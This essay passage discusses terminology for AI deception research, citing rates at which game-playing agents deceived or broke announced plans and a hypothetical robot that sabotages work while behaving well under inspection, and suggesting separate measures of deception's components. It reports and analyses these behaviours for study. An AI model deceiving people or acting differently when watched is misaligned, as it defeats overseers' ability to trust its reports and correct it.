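Words such as "lie", "plan" and "betray" can lead readers to apply assumptions about people to machines. Someone who reads that loyal agents deceived in 28.65% of their messages will probably imagine that the agents knew the truth and hid it. "Premeditated" suggests guilt, though in these studies it means only that a plan and an announcement differed. The words also suggest a stable character, but GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another.

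Avoiding these words entirely would also have a drawback. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. If an operator supposes that a robot wants the job to fail, she can predict that it will drop glass disproportionately often, that it will be careful when someone is inspecting, and that a small bonus won't change its behaviour. She would not get these predictions from a list of its past drops, and she can check each one without deciding whether the robot has a mind.

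Researchers can also avoid much of the confusion by reporting the components of deception separately. For a false report, they can record, for example, whether the agent had seen the truth, whether it could gain from the recipient's mistake, and whether it would have sent the same report if nobody could act on it. This would distinguish a scout that repeats a rumour from a spy that invents one. None of these tests measures whether a machine feels anything, such as guilt or resentment, when it misleads someone.
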